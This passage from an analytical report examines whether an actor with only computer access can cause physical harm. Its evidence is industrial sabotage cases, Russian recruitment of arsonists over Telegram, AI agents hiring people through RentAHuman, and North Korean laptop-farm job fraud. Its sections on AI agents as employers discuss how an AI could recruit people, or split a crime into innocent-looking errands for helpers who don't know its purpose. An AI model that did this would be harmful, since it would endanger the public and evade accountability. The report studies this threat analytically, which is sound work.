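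The attack on an Israeli food producer in 2026 is much better documented. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) summarizes a report by Profero, the company that handled the response. Profero blamed Cyber Isnaad Front, a group directed by the Iranian state. The attackers changed valve settings in the producer's carbon dioxide refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The system also released carbon dioxide into the air. The attackers also changed the password on the central controller, which locked the operators out.

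The engineers could not get identical compressors, so they spent most of a week reworking much of the system. Anomali's *Iranian cyber operations enter most dangerous phase*, a security company's blog post, reports that three compressors were destroyed and that the physical damage required no malicious software. Profero described two related incidents. In one, the attackers erased a controller's configuration, which took several days to restore. In the other, they changed safety limits and alarm settings, which would have spoiled food if the staff had not noticed.

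The attackers had no one on site, as far as anyone has reported. This is good evidence that an actor with only computer access can destroy heavy machinery, though on a modest scale.

An Australian case from 2000 that often appears on lists of remote attacks was only partly remote, because the attacker had to be within radio range. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled pumping equipment for the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. After the local council refused him a job, he drove around the district with a laptop and a radio and sent commands to the pumping stations. The attack spilled more than 250,000 gallons of raw sewage, according to Control Global. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes another partly remote case, in which a student in Taiwan stopped four trains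 for 48 minutes in April 2026 by sending a false alarm from handheld radios.

| Case | Damage | Recovery | Preparation | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Over 250,000 gallons of sewage spilled | Unknown | Earlier job with the contractor | Mixed |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Months | Years | Mixed |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours; months for the control systems | At least six months | Unaided |
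| Ukraine, 2016 | A fifth of Kyiv's power lost | A little over an hour | Months | Unaided |
| Triton, 2017 | Two plant shutdowns | Apparently days | About three years | Unaided |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | Fire and spilled steel; extent disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Probably unaided |
| Poland, 2025 | Controllers disabled at about 30 sites; no power lost | Unknown | Months at the heating plant | Unaided |
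| Israeli food producer, 2026 | Three compressors | Most of a week | Unknown | Unaided |

### How much the attacker has to know

ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, was struck by how much attackers differed in skill in the second quarter of 2026. It singled out the food plant attackers for their understanding of industrial refrigeration and called many other recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy." *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, a Help Net Security news article about the review, concludes more bluntly that the few incidents that reached machinery, out of roughly forty, differed mainly in whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but foreseeing what liquid carbon dioxide will do to a compressor takes some knowledge of refrigeration.

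ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, is at the bottom of the scale of damage. It was meant to raise chlorine levels, flow and pressure. But the code for changing chlorine levels only adds text to a settings file, and the code for communicating with controllers is unfinished. The program never reaches either part, because it first checks whether it is running in Israel. A coding error makes the check give the wrong result, and the program deletes itself.

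Fast16 is a program from 2005 that researchers identified only in 2026. It spreads through office networks and, without touching any machinery, alters the results of engineering simulations so that engineers would base their designs on false numbers. One of its functions acts only when a simulated material is denser than 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and exceeds 30 only under extreme compression, as in an exploding nuclear weapon, so whoever wrote fast16 clearly knew a lot about weapon design.

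An attacker seems to need careful testing as well as knowledge of the machinery, and such testing seems hard for someone who doesn't own a copy of the plant. Help Net Security goes too far in calling knowledge of the machinery the whole difference between the food plant and ZionSiphon, because a coding error unrelated to water treatment is enough to make ZionSiphon useless. Triton's developers had studied the safety controllers for a long time, and their program still revealed their presence.

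Attackers can also do damage with very little knowledge if they can reach enough badly protected sites. On the weekend of October 10, 2026, hackers made refrigerators in French supermarkets defrost continuously and set their target temperature to 50 degrees Celsius (122 degrees Fahrenheit), according to Xinhua's *Cyberattack on refrigeration systems hits French supermarkets* (2026). The controllers came from one Danish manufacturer, Danfoss, and the attackers targeted older versions of its software, Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*.

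A cyberattack on refrigeration systems hit 700 supermarkets, according to ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026). Early reports had counted nearly 400. Food spoiled and some equipment caught fire, according to CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* (2026). Early estimates put the losses at up to several million euros. If the total was €5 million, the average loss was about €7,000 per store.

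This attack resembles the invented cold-storage warehouse, but at hundreds of sites. Defrosting is an ordinary function of a refrigerator, so the attackers only had to find the controllers and misuse a setting. It is unclear who they were. Okunytė's *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* (2026) reports that pro-Russian groups claimed the attack, while YAC News' *Europe's cyber sabotage outpaces its defences* (2026) says France blames Iran. Okunytė adds that 13,000 European refrigeration systems were still vulnerable in early November. American agencies have since warned about the same kind of attack, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses* (2026).

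Other cases involve unskilled attackers too. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of volunteers whom Russia directs against utilities in 20 NATO countries. The attacks have burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026). One attack ruptured a water main in Køge, Denmark. In 2025 activists used controls that the operator of a Norwegian dam had left exposed to the internet to open its floodgates for several hours.

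An attacker could do large damage either by learning one plant very well or by finding a simple weakness that thousands of sites share. Neither approach has yet produced a disaster. The first has required expertise that few groups have, although an AI model recently showed an intruder at a Mexican water utility which system led to the controls. Attacks of the second kind have so far hit mostly small sites where staff could step in.

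### Stopping work without breaking machines

The most expensive attacks have left the machinery intact. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid a destructive program, later named NotPetya, in an update to accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used. It spread by itself through the networks of companies with offices there and made their computers unusable. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, port gates stopped working and trucks queued outside because no computer could show where each container was. The company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days and lost up to $300 million. The drug company Merck, which had to halt some production, claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The White House estimated the total damage worldwide at more than $10 billion.

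The attackers behind NotPetya didn't need to know how a port crane or a vaccine line works. Modern companies depend on their office computers to decide what to make and where to send it, so an attacker who erases those computers stops the physical work too. Once released, NotPetya spread on its own and needed little attention, and it hit many companies that its makers had probably never thought about.

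Timothy B. Lee estimates that attacks on physical systems could become 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging and still be only a nuisance. He may well be right about the attacks that broke machines. A thousand times the loss at the Israeli food plant is 3,000 compressors, which the world could replace. His estimate is harder to defend if it includes NotPetya, which he may not have been counting, since it broke no machines. If an attack of that size comes once a decade, the average cost is $1 billion a year. A thousand times that is $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1 percent of world economic output, which wouldn't end civilization but would be much more than a nuisance.

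Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, stopped its UK factories for more than a month in 2025 after an apparent ransomware attack. Ginter and colleagues report $258 million in direct recovery costs, about $1 billion in total losses for the company, and $2.5 billion in losses for the British economy, including the company's suppliers. They rank the attack as costlier than NotPetya, but only because they compare it with the loss of a single NotPetya victim. The $2.5 billion is about a quarter of the White House total for NotPetya.

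An attack on one company can stop its customers' machines. In March 2026 hackers disrupted Intoxalock, an American maker of breathalyzers that prevent a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. The devices need regular calibration through the company's servers, so some drivers could not start their cars while the servers were down. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q1 2026* (2026) describes the case.

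Such disruption is most likely to kill people in hospitals. Ransomware can cut doctors off from medical records, scans and laboratory results, and can force ambulances to take patients elsewhere. Proving that an attack caused a particular death is very difficult because the patients at greatest risk are already seriously ill. In September 2020, an ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman to another city because ransomware had closed the emergency department of Düsseldorf's university hospital. She died, and prosecutors investigated for homicide but concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

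In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result had been one of several factors in a patient's death.

Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, health policy researchers at the University of Minnesota, estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients from 2016 to 2021. They studied patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began. About 4 in 100 of them died there, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. The researchers counted only people on Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers those over 65, so the full number is probably higher. They had to assume that nothing else made these patients sicker than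 usual, which is reasonable because hackers don't time attacks by how ill the patients are.

None of the sabotage cases in the table has a confirmed death, so the deadliest attacks through computers have probably come from criminals who attacked ordinary hospital computers for money and didn't plan to hurt anyone.

### Counting the attacks

Ginter and his colleagues counted 57 attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down 25 percent from 76 in 2024. They included only deliberate, publicly known attacks that affected manufacturing, transport, building controls or other industrial infrastructure and had consequences such as a production stoppage, damaged equipment or an injury. Most of the 57 were probably ransomware attacks. Governments and activists, who are more likely to want physical damage, accounted for 14, twice as many as the year before.

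The total mostly counts interruptions rather than broken machines. In earlier years, intruders had interfered with the industrial controls in only about 30 percent of cases. In another 30 percent, companies shut down as a precaution, and in most of the rest they stopped operating because they, a supplier or a customer had lost office systems. For 2025, most public reports were too vague to classify. Not all of the 57 cases involved computer access. One was a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea because of satellite navigation jamming, which requires a radio transmitter.

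The number also excludes hospitals, shops and telephone networks, because their systems differ too much from those of industry. It leaves out the Polish attack because the power stayed on. Companies increasingly disclose only what the law requires, and governments at war may hide what happened, so the true figure is higher. According to the report, it is probably not vastly higher, since a stopped factory or a blackout is hard to conceal.

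Waterfall Security Solutions publishes the count with an incident database called ICS STRIVE. The company sells hardware that separates control networks from the internet, and the report recommends such hardware, so the company gains if readers worry. But it reported a fall, listed every incident so that others could check, and rejected claims of huge numbers of secret attacks. It attributes most of the fall to a drop in ransomware attacks. The likely reasons it lists include some gangs now stealing files without locking them, disarray among the gangs after a major one closed, and better law enforcement. It expects the numbers to rise again in 2026 and 2027, a forecast that deserves more suspicion than the count.

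Experts disagree about how many attacks have destroyed equipment. Sinclair Koelemij, an industrial security specialist, argued in July 2025 that Stuxnet was still the only fully documented case. Joe Weiss, an engineer who keeps his own database of incidents, replied in Control Global with about a dozen others. Some are persuasive, such as that of a systems administrator who was dismissed by a paper mill in 2014 and then used remote access to do more than $1 million in damage to the mill and its operations.

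Weiss's list also includes cases with no known break-in. One is carmakers' cheating on emissions tests, which the manufacturers built into their own cars. Another is a water pump that burned out in the American Midwest in 2011 after someone logged in from Russia. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion, and the login belonged to a contractor on vacation in Russia. The compressors in Israel are a better answer to Koelemij, because the company that handled the response described both the changed settings and the machines that engineers had to replace.

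## Can someone at a computer get strangers to act in the physical world?

Much of the physical world isn't connected to a network, so someone with only a computer who wants to burn down a warehouse has to recruit a person to set the fire. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia's intelligence services and their contractors have recruited such people across Europe, often through the messaging app Telegram. The arrests and trials that followed are the best evidence on whether strangers will do dangerous things for someone they know only online.

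Russia turned to strangers partly because it had few of its own people left to send. Daly's *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* quotes an editor of a study of the campaign as saying that EU countries had expelled over 600 Russian operatives since 2018.

### A warehouse fire in London

The judge in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) gives the fullest account of one attack. In June 2023 Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer in Leicester, joined a Telegram channel for supporters of the Wagner Group, a mercenary company that the Russian state was then taking under its direct control. He came into contact with an account called Privet Bot ("Hi Bot"). Within days of writing to it he had a target, according to a CNN report on the trial carried by KRDO, a Colorado television station. The target was two warehouse units in Leyton, east London,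 from which two companies shipped goods to Ukraine, including satellite internet equipment.

On March 20, 2024, Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in south London, who passed it on to his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who found a driver he knew through his mother. They bought gasoline on the way to Leyton. Rose lit the fire shortly before midnight while Mensah filmed it and streamed the video to Earl, who wasn't there. Eight fire engines and 60 firefighters came. The fire caused about £1.3 million (roughly $1.7 million) in damage. Nobody was hurt, although people lived in flats a few meters away.

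The court heard that Earl and Reeves never left their bedrooms while they organized the attack, The Independent reported. Wagner also acted remotely. It recruited Earl without sending anyone to Britain, and Earl then had a building burned in a city he didn't visit. The last people to join were recruited through ordinary friendships, though. Wagner needed one willing person online, and that person's contacts supplied the rest. Britain's Crown Prosecution Service said the three men convicted of carrying out the arson didn't know they were working for Wagner.

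The crew did the job badly. Rose dropped a knife at the scene, and police traced it to him through DNA. Reeves boasted to a friend. Earl's paymasters complained about the clumsiness and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Counterterrorism detectives took over the case after learning of a fire at a Madrid warehouse belonging to the same Ukrainian company, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*. They arrested Earl three weeks after the Leyton fire and found his Telegram messages on his phone. He is serving 17 years, and the five others sentenced received between 7 and 12.

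Even so, Earl wanted more work, and when police caught him he was planning to attack a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair, central London, and to kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident. He had commissioned a video survey of the premises and agreed on a price of £25,000 with a man in Wales who said he could arrange the attack. Police prevented the attack and the kidnapping, but they had no way to reach whoever was typing as Privet Bot.

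### Contact, tasks and pay

Privet Bot was still recruiting three months after Earl's arrest. *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (OCCRP, 2024) describes how journalists from OCCRP, an investigative reporting network, and four partner outlets wrote to the bot in July 2024, posing as an Estonian land surveyor who needed money. The journalists chose a language and a country from pre-programmed menus, and then what seemed to be a real person took over. The recruiter wanted proof of identity, asked about military experience and was disappointed that the surveyor would be working alone. He offered $10,000 for burning a tank and the same for a murder, but first he wanted the surveyor to practice with a firebomb in a forest and send a video.

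The recruiter gave him no address to attack and told him to suggest targets. The reporters stopped there, so the exchange is evidence of an offer, but not of the ability to pay or carry out a plan. Four of the five security agencies they consulted said the exchange closely resembled real cases.

Other recruiters seem to ask for even less. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defense research institute RUSI, draws on a workshop of police, researchers and journalists in Warsaw in November 2025. Some participants had also posed as recruits on Telegram. They had to send only a copy of a passport or a few personal details, which nobody checked, and the recruiter then sent them a list of tasks to choose from.

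In the cases RUSI collected, the price was a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for putting up a camera, and as much as $10,000 for a murder. Recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer people in Western Europe. These figures come from people RUSI doesn't name and are mostly sums promised, not sums paid. Several recruits got nothing. The teenager who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 had been promised €10,000 but received a used car.

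Tasks and pay usually start small and grow. Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian living in London, had already done minor jobs for a man he had never met, whose number he had saved as "EL Money." In May 2025 he set fire to a car for EL. The acquaintance who was supposed to film it ran off after two seconds, once he realized what was happening, and EL paid nothing. Within a week Lavrynovych had set fire to the front doors of two houses for him. People were asleep in both houses, and one person had to escape onto the roof.

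One of the houses belonged to Keir Starmer, the British prime minister at the time, and the car had once been his. Lavrynovych neither knew nor cared, according to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026). He was sometimes too poor to eat properly and wanted money for his father's medical treatment. The judge, who sentenced him to seven years, called his cause "unknown" and did not say who EL was, so the case can't be counted as Russian sabotage. It is still strong evidence about remote recruitment, because EL got a stranger to set two more fires after refusing to pay for the first.

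Both London recruiters relied on video. A remote recruiter can't see whether the job was done, so the helper has to film it, and police can later find the video on a phone.

Recruiters probably fail far more often than they succeed. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security institute, told OCCRP the method was "trash fishing," with a low success rate and hardly any cost. Nobody outside the Russian services knows how many people a recruiter writes to for each attack. Reports from Ukraine give some idea of how often people refuse. The country's security service, the SBU, set up a Telegram chatbot where people could report recruitment attempts, and it received more than 1,300 reports, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington. The SBU said Russia was making more attempts in Ukraine with less success.

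### Counting saboteurs

The largest public count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, a Slovak research institute. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. About a quarter had criminal records, 11 were under 18, and roughly 90 percent acted with at least one other person. Money was the main motive overall. Nearly all of the 26 perpetrators with clear pro-Kremlin views acted out of conviction, but most were also willing to take payment.

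The researchers add an incident only when a finished investigation or other evidence lets them attribute it confidently to Moscow. This makes the list reliable but slow to include incidents. Of the 41 incidents they added in February 2026, 29 took place before the period the update covers. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, whereas the list has 15 German incidents for all four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the Russian campaign could still be much larger than the list shows.

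According to Daly, 89 of the 110 incidents in the first edition were attacks that went ahead, and authorities foiled the other 21. That 81 percent is not a success rate for recruiters, because the count leaves out people who accepted an offer and then did nothing, or who blocked the recruiter. Calling all 89 attacks successes is also generous, since they include graffiti and stickers. Only about a quarter of the 110 incidents involved arson or explosives.

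In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (2026), Bart Schuurman, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, used social network analysis to map who dealt with whom among 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and similar acts from 2022 to 2025. Intelligence officers sat at the top and worked through handlers and intermediaries, although some carelessly left direct links to the people at the bottom. More than a third of the 145 took part in several operations, and more than a quarter worked in several countries.

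The usual label for these recruits, "disposable agents," is partly wrong. An earlier version of Schuurman (2025), *Russia's disposable agents*, covered 127 people and used the label in its title, but the published article calls them "low-level agents." A 2026 opinion piece in The Moscow Times, *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works*, objects more sharply, arguing that governments focus on the recruits who were caught and discarded and so overlook those who were not caught and are moving on to harder work.

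That criticism is fair for both datasets. Researchers can describe only the people whom police or journalists have identified, and those are likely to be the careless ones, so the datasets probably make the typical recruit look less competent than he is. They probably also make recruiting look easier than it is, because they leave out the people who said no. The two lists must overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many entries twice.

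### Who had met whom

The 95 percent figure covers recruits who weren't on an intelligence service's payroll, but some of them already knew their handlers. ICCT describes a common pattern among refugees from Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Someone they knew before the war, who stayed behind and works for Russian military intelligence (the GRU), asks them for a favor. Other recruits had met their handlers in prison or trained with them. An AI agent would have none of those ties, so only the cases in which handlers found and managed recruits entirely remotely test what someone can do with just a computer.

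ICCT doesn't count them separately. The better-documented cases can at least be sorted.

| Case | Tie to the handler | Result | Tests the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London warehouse, 2024 | Telegram only | About £1.3 million in damage | Yes |
| Three London fires, 2025 | Never met; handler unidentified | Car destroyed, two occupied houses set alight | Yes, though perhaps not Russian |
| Graffiti on Islamic sites in London, 2025 | Russian-backed Telegram channels offering £100 for videos | Several sites defaced | Probably |
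| Pig heads outside Paris mosques, 2025 | Reportedly trained in person in Serbia | Public alarm; 11 arrests | No |
| Polish railway, 2025 | One attacker reportedly had long-standing ties to Russian intelligence | Track blown up; a train narrowly missed the gap | No |
| Dieter S. and two others, Germany | Former commander in a separatist militia | Planned attacks on NATO bases and railways | No |

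The sample is small, but it shows a fairly clear split between what strangers and established contacts have done. Strangers who knew their handlers only online have set fires, painted walls and taken photographs. The Polish railway bombing, which was technically harder and could have killed a train's passengers, involved a man who already had experience and a relationship with the intelligence service. In principle a stranger could do that too, but a handler has good reasons not to give explosives to someone who may be a journalist, a police officer or incompetent.

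None of the fires needed the kind of accomplices Timothy B. Lee doubted an AI could find, people who would help for months and keep it secret. Lavrynovych's jobs each took a bus ride and a few minutes. These cases do support Lee's doubt about secrecy, since the London crew could barely keep quiet for a month, but a handler who wants fifty such fires can hire fifty people who each know about only one.

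### Moscow hires professionals

Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) said in 2026 that Russian services had still relied mainly on one-time agents found on the internet in 2023. In 2024 and 2025, it said, the services put more effort into "complex sabotage cells" built on organized crime groups, preferred former soldiers and police officers, and trained more people inside Russia (*Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

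Training people and working with gangs costs more than typing messages, and it puts Russian officers and their contacts at risk of discovery. Moscow most likely did it anyway because online recruits weren't good enough for what it wanted next. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had similarly described Russia's criminal recruits in 2024 as unreliable and unprofessional, and said his side could usually catch them.

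The shift is one agency's interpretation, however, and it comes from the country that Russia attacks most. Even if the shift is real, online recruitment may still have served Russia's aims. A fire that costs a few thousand dollars, ties up detectives for a year and frightens companies that ship to Ukraine is worth the money to Russia even if the arsonists go to prison. The GRU has even advertised openly for recruits. RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* describes a video, signed in the name of Russian military intelligence, that directs Russian speakers abroad to a Telegram bot.

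The human cases therefore suggest that someone with money and an internet connection can get strangers to do simple, destructive things that take an evening. For skilled or closely timed work, one state has gone back to using people it can train and vet, despite having strong reasons to prefer remote helpers. Attempts to arrange murders remotely have a particularly poor record. For example, the founder of the online drug market Silk Road paid for several killings that never happened.

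### AI agents as employers

As far as anyone knows, humans did the recruiting in all of these cases, but AI agents can now hire people too. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani built RentAHuman, a website for this purpose, in a day and a half and launched it on February 1, 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People list their skills, location and hourly rate on the site. An AI agent searches the profiles, posts a task and pays in cryptocurrency when someone has done it.

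RentAHuman's first weeks were unimpressive. Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One agent offered $40 for collecting a package from a post office. Thirty people applied, but none collected the package. A reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

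JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the platform was claiming more than 776,000 sign-ups by July. The number of finished jobs would be more informative, since people who sign up may never do any work. The tasks JURIST lists are small and sometimes odd, such as checking that a shop exists at its address or holding up a street sign for a photograph. In February an agent asked for someone to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 7:30 p.m. with a cold Pepsi. The company's profile at Y Combinator, the startup investor that backs it, also mentions paid data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat.

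In most of these jobs, the agent works for a company or developer who connected it to the site and supplied the money, so it is hard to say how much the agent decided. The Pepsi order may have been a man showing off. Still, an agent can describe a physical task, choose a person and pay on completion. Privet Bot recruited people the same way, though it did not pay all of them.

AI agents have also brought people together without paying them. In June 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, wrote a story and invited people to celebrate it in a San Francisco park. They aimed for 100 guests, and 23 came. A human volunteer ran the event on site. Attending an event in a park is very different from being an accomplice, and many guests probably came for the novelty of being invited by AI agents.

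### Helpers who don't know what they are helping with

The law researcher Joshua Krook thinks the danger lies in people who help with a crime without knowing it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he imagines an AI agent that divides a crime into errands and gives each to a different person on an ordinary freelance site. One rents a van, another rents storage space, and a third buys event tickets. Each errand is legal, and none of them sees enough of the plan to be suspicious.

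English law calls a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an innocent agent, and holds the planner guilty instead. In an old case that Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she didn't know about the poison. Krook argues that if the planner is an AI agent, there may be no one to convict, because the software isn't a legal person, the developer didn't foresee the crime, and the user may have asked only for a way to make money. He proposes holding users and hired helpers strictly liable (without proof of intent) for widely known risks.

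Krook's paper is a legal analysis with invented scenarios. He concludes from RentAHuman and similar sites that fairly simple agents can already commit physical crimes through other people. The sites show that an agent can place the orders, but not that it could plan a crime whose parts fit together when helpers arrive late or buy the wrong thing. An agent that couldn't get a package out of a post office for $40 wasn't close to planning such a crime.

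People have sometimes helped carry out a plot while knowing very little about it. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur, and he died. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video show. Malaysian prosecutors later dropped the murder charges against them. But the North Koreans who hired the women had met them in person, rehearsed the prank with them and were at the airport that day, so the case only partly shows what someone could do from a computer.

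The London fires suggest a limit to how much an agent can hide from the people it recruits. Mensah and his friends didn't know whom they were working for, but they knew they were burning a warehouse. Daly reports that more than half of the recruits in the first ICCT and GLOBSEC study also knew who their employer was. In the two London cases, only one person seems not to have known what was planned, an acquaintance of Lavrynovych who ran off when he saw the flames. An agent can hide the purpose of renting a van more easily than the purpose of pouring gasoline on a door, so some step in most violent crimes needs either a willing person or a disguise as good as the one in Kuala Lumpur.

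Krook's method works better when no step looks violent, or when the agent does the criminal part itself through a computer and needs people only for related errands. Some of the Americans who received and plugged in laptops for North Korean remote workers may have been helpers of that kind.

### How persuasive is AI?

An AI recruiter might make up for having no face by being unusually persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that their AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. The donations matter more here than the debates because they required people to do something that costs money, not just agree with an argument.

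Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026) found a much weaker effect when the persuasion was hidden. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. Slowly and secretly manipulating people who came to a chatbot for something else therefore looks like a poor way to build a following, at least on a political question where they already had a view.

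Recruiters, though, don't work covertly in that sense. Privet Bot said what it wanted in the first few minutes and named a price. That is closer to the open conversation and the canvassers' request for money, where AI did well. But most people already approve of charity, and donating carries no risk of prison. Neither experiment measured whether a model could get someone to break the law, and researchers could hardly run one that did.

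Eloquence may also matter less than these studies imply. Privet Bot was brisk and sometimes rude, and EL didn't pay. They found people who were broke, bored or already sympathetic, and didn't need anyone else to respond.

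## Can someone hold a job without ever appearing in person?

Since about 2017, North Korean workers have taken remote computing jobs under false names, many of them at American companies. They have to pass an employer's checks and then keep up the deception for months, and they hand most of their pay to the state. UN sanctions require other countries to send home North Koreans who earn money there, so few employers would knowingly hire one.

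Many honest remote employees also never meet their employers, but they have a legal name, an address where they can receive parcels, and the ability to take a drug test in person. A North Korean programmer in the Chinese city of Shenyang can do the work but has none of these in the United States, so the scheme is a good test of how far an actor with only computer access can get in the job market.

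### From application to salary

North Korean ministries, weapons agencies and party offices run the teams, most of which operate from China. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by 11 governments, each team has a manager who must bring in at least $10,000 a month per worker.

The worker first needs an identity, which he can steal, rent or invent. Ukrainian brokers sell packages of verified accounts for freelance sites, LinkedIn and payment services at an average of $120 to $160. He then applies for jobs and interviews by video. If he is hired, the company sends a laptop to what it thinks is his home.

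The laptop goes to a facilitator, who plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Some facilitators instead attach a small device called a KVM switch (for keyboard, video and mouse), which does the same thing without software on the laptop. A home that hosts several of these computers is called a laptop farm. The employer sees an ordinary American internet connection. The salary goes into a US account under a false name or a shell company's name, and from there to China or elsewhere.

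| Step | What the worker does from abroad | Who has to be there in person |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Buys, steals or forges documents | Sometimes a real person who lends a name or verifies an account |
| Application | Writes a résumé and applies | Nobody |
| Interview | Answers by video, or feeds answers to someone else | Sometimes a stand-in on camera |
| Screening | Sends forged papers | A stand-in, if the employer wants a drug test or fingerprints |
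| Laptop | Controls it over the internet | Someone at the delivery address, for as long as the job lasts |
| Daily work | Does it or pays a freelancer to do it | Nobody |
| Salary | Moves it between accounts | Often an account holder, and later someone who turns it into cash |

The laptop is the hardest part to handle remotely, because someone has to receive it at a physical address and restart it when necessary. Banking remotely has become easier. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* (2026), Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold identities to overseas workers, gave his customers access to the US financial system through money transfer companies, so nobody had to visit an American bank.

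Most of these jobs are helped cases, but some are mixed. Kejia Wang, who managed a group of laptop hosts from New Jersey, traveled to China twice in 2023 to meet people behind the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. North Korean officials in China also move the workers' earnings through Chinese bank cards. A computer-only actor with no organization behind it would have no such people to rely on.

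### What the court cases add up to

Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms from her home in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that she helped North Koreans use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 US businesses, including a car manufacturer and one of the top five television networks. Investigators found more than 90 laptops in her home, with notes identifying the company and false employee for each. She had also shipped 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

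Kejia Wang's group placed workers at more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026). Three weeks later, the department announced sentences in two separate cases, those of Matthew Knoot in Nashville and Erick Prince in New York. *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026) gives combined totals of "nearly 70" companies and $1.2 million, but the two cases look very different individually.

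In the newest case, the helpers allegedly divided the work. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes an October indictment, which alleges that Michael Bostelle lent his name and a fake driver's license, Juan Pena hosted laptops at home, and a third American kept about two dozen more laptops online and moved the money. Prosecutors have not charged the third American.

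| Case | Years | Companies | Revenue | Revenue per company | Known pay to US helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 2020–2023 | 309 | $17 million | $55,000 | Unclear |
| Wang | 2021–2024 | Over 100 | $5 million | About $50,000 | Nearly $700,000 |
| Knoot | 2022–2023 | 4 | $250,000 | $62,500 | $15,100 |
| Prince | 2020–2024 | 64 | $943,000 | $14,700 | $89,000 |
| Bostelle and Pena (alleged) | 2019–2025 | About 70 | $3 million | $43,000 | Unclear |

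An American software developer typically earns well over $100,000 a year, so most of these averages come to about half a year's pay or less. That suggests many of the jobs lasted months rather than years, though prosecutors haven't published how long individual workers stayed.

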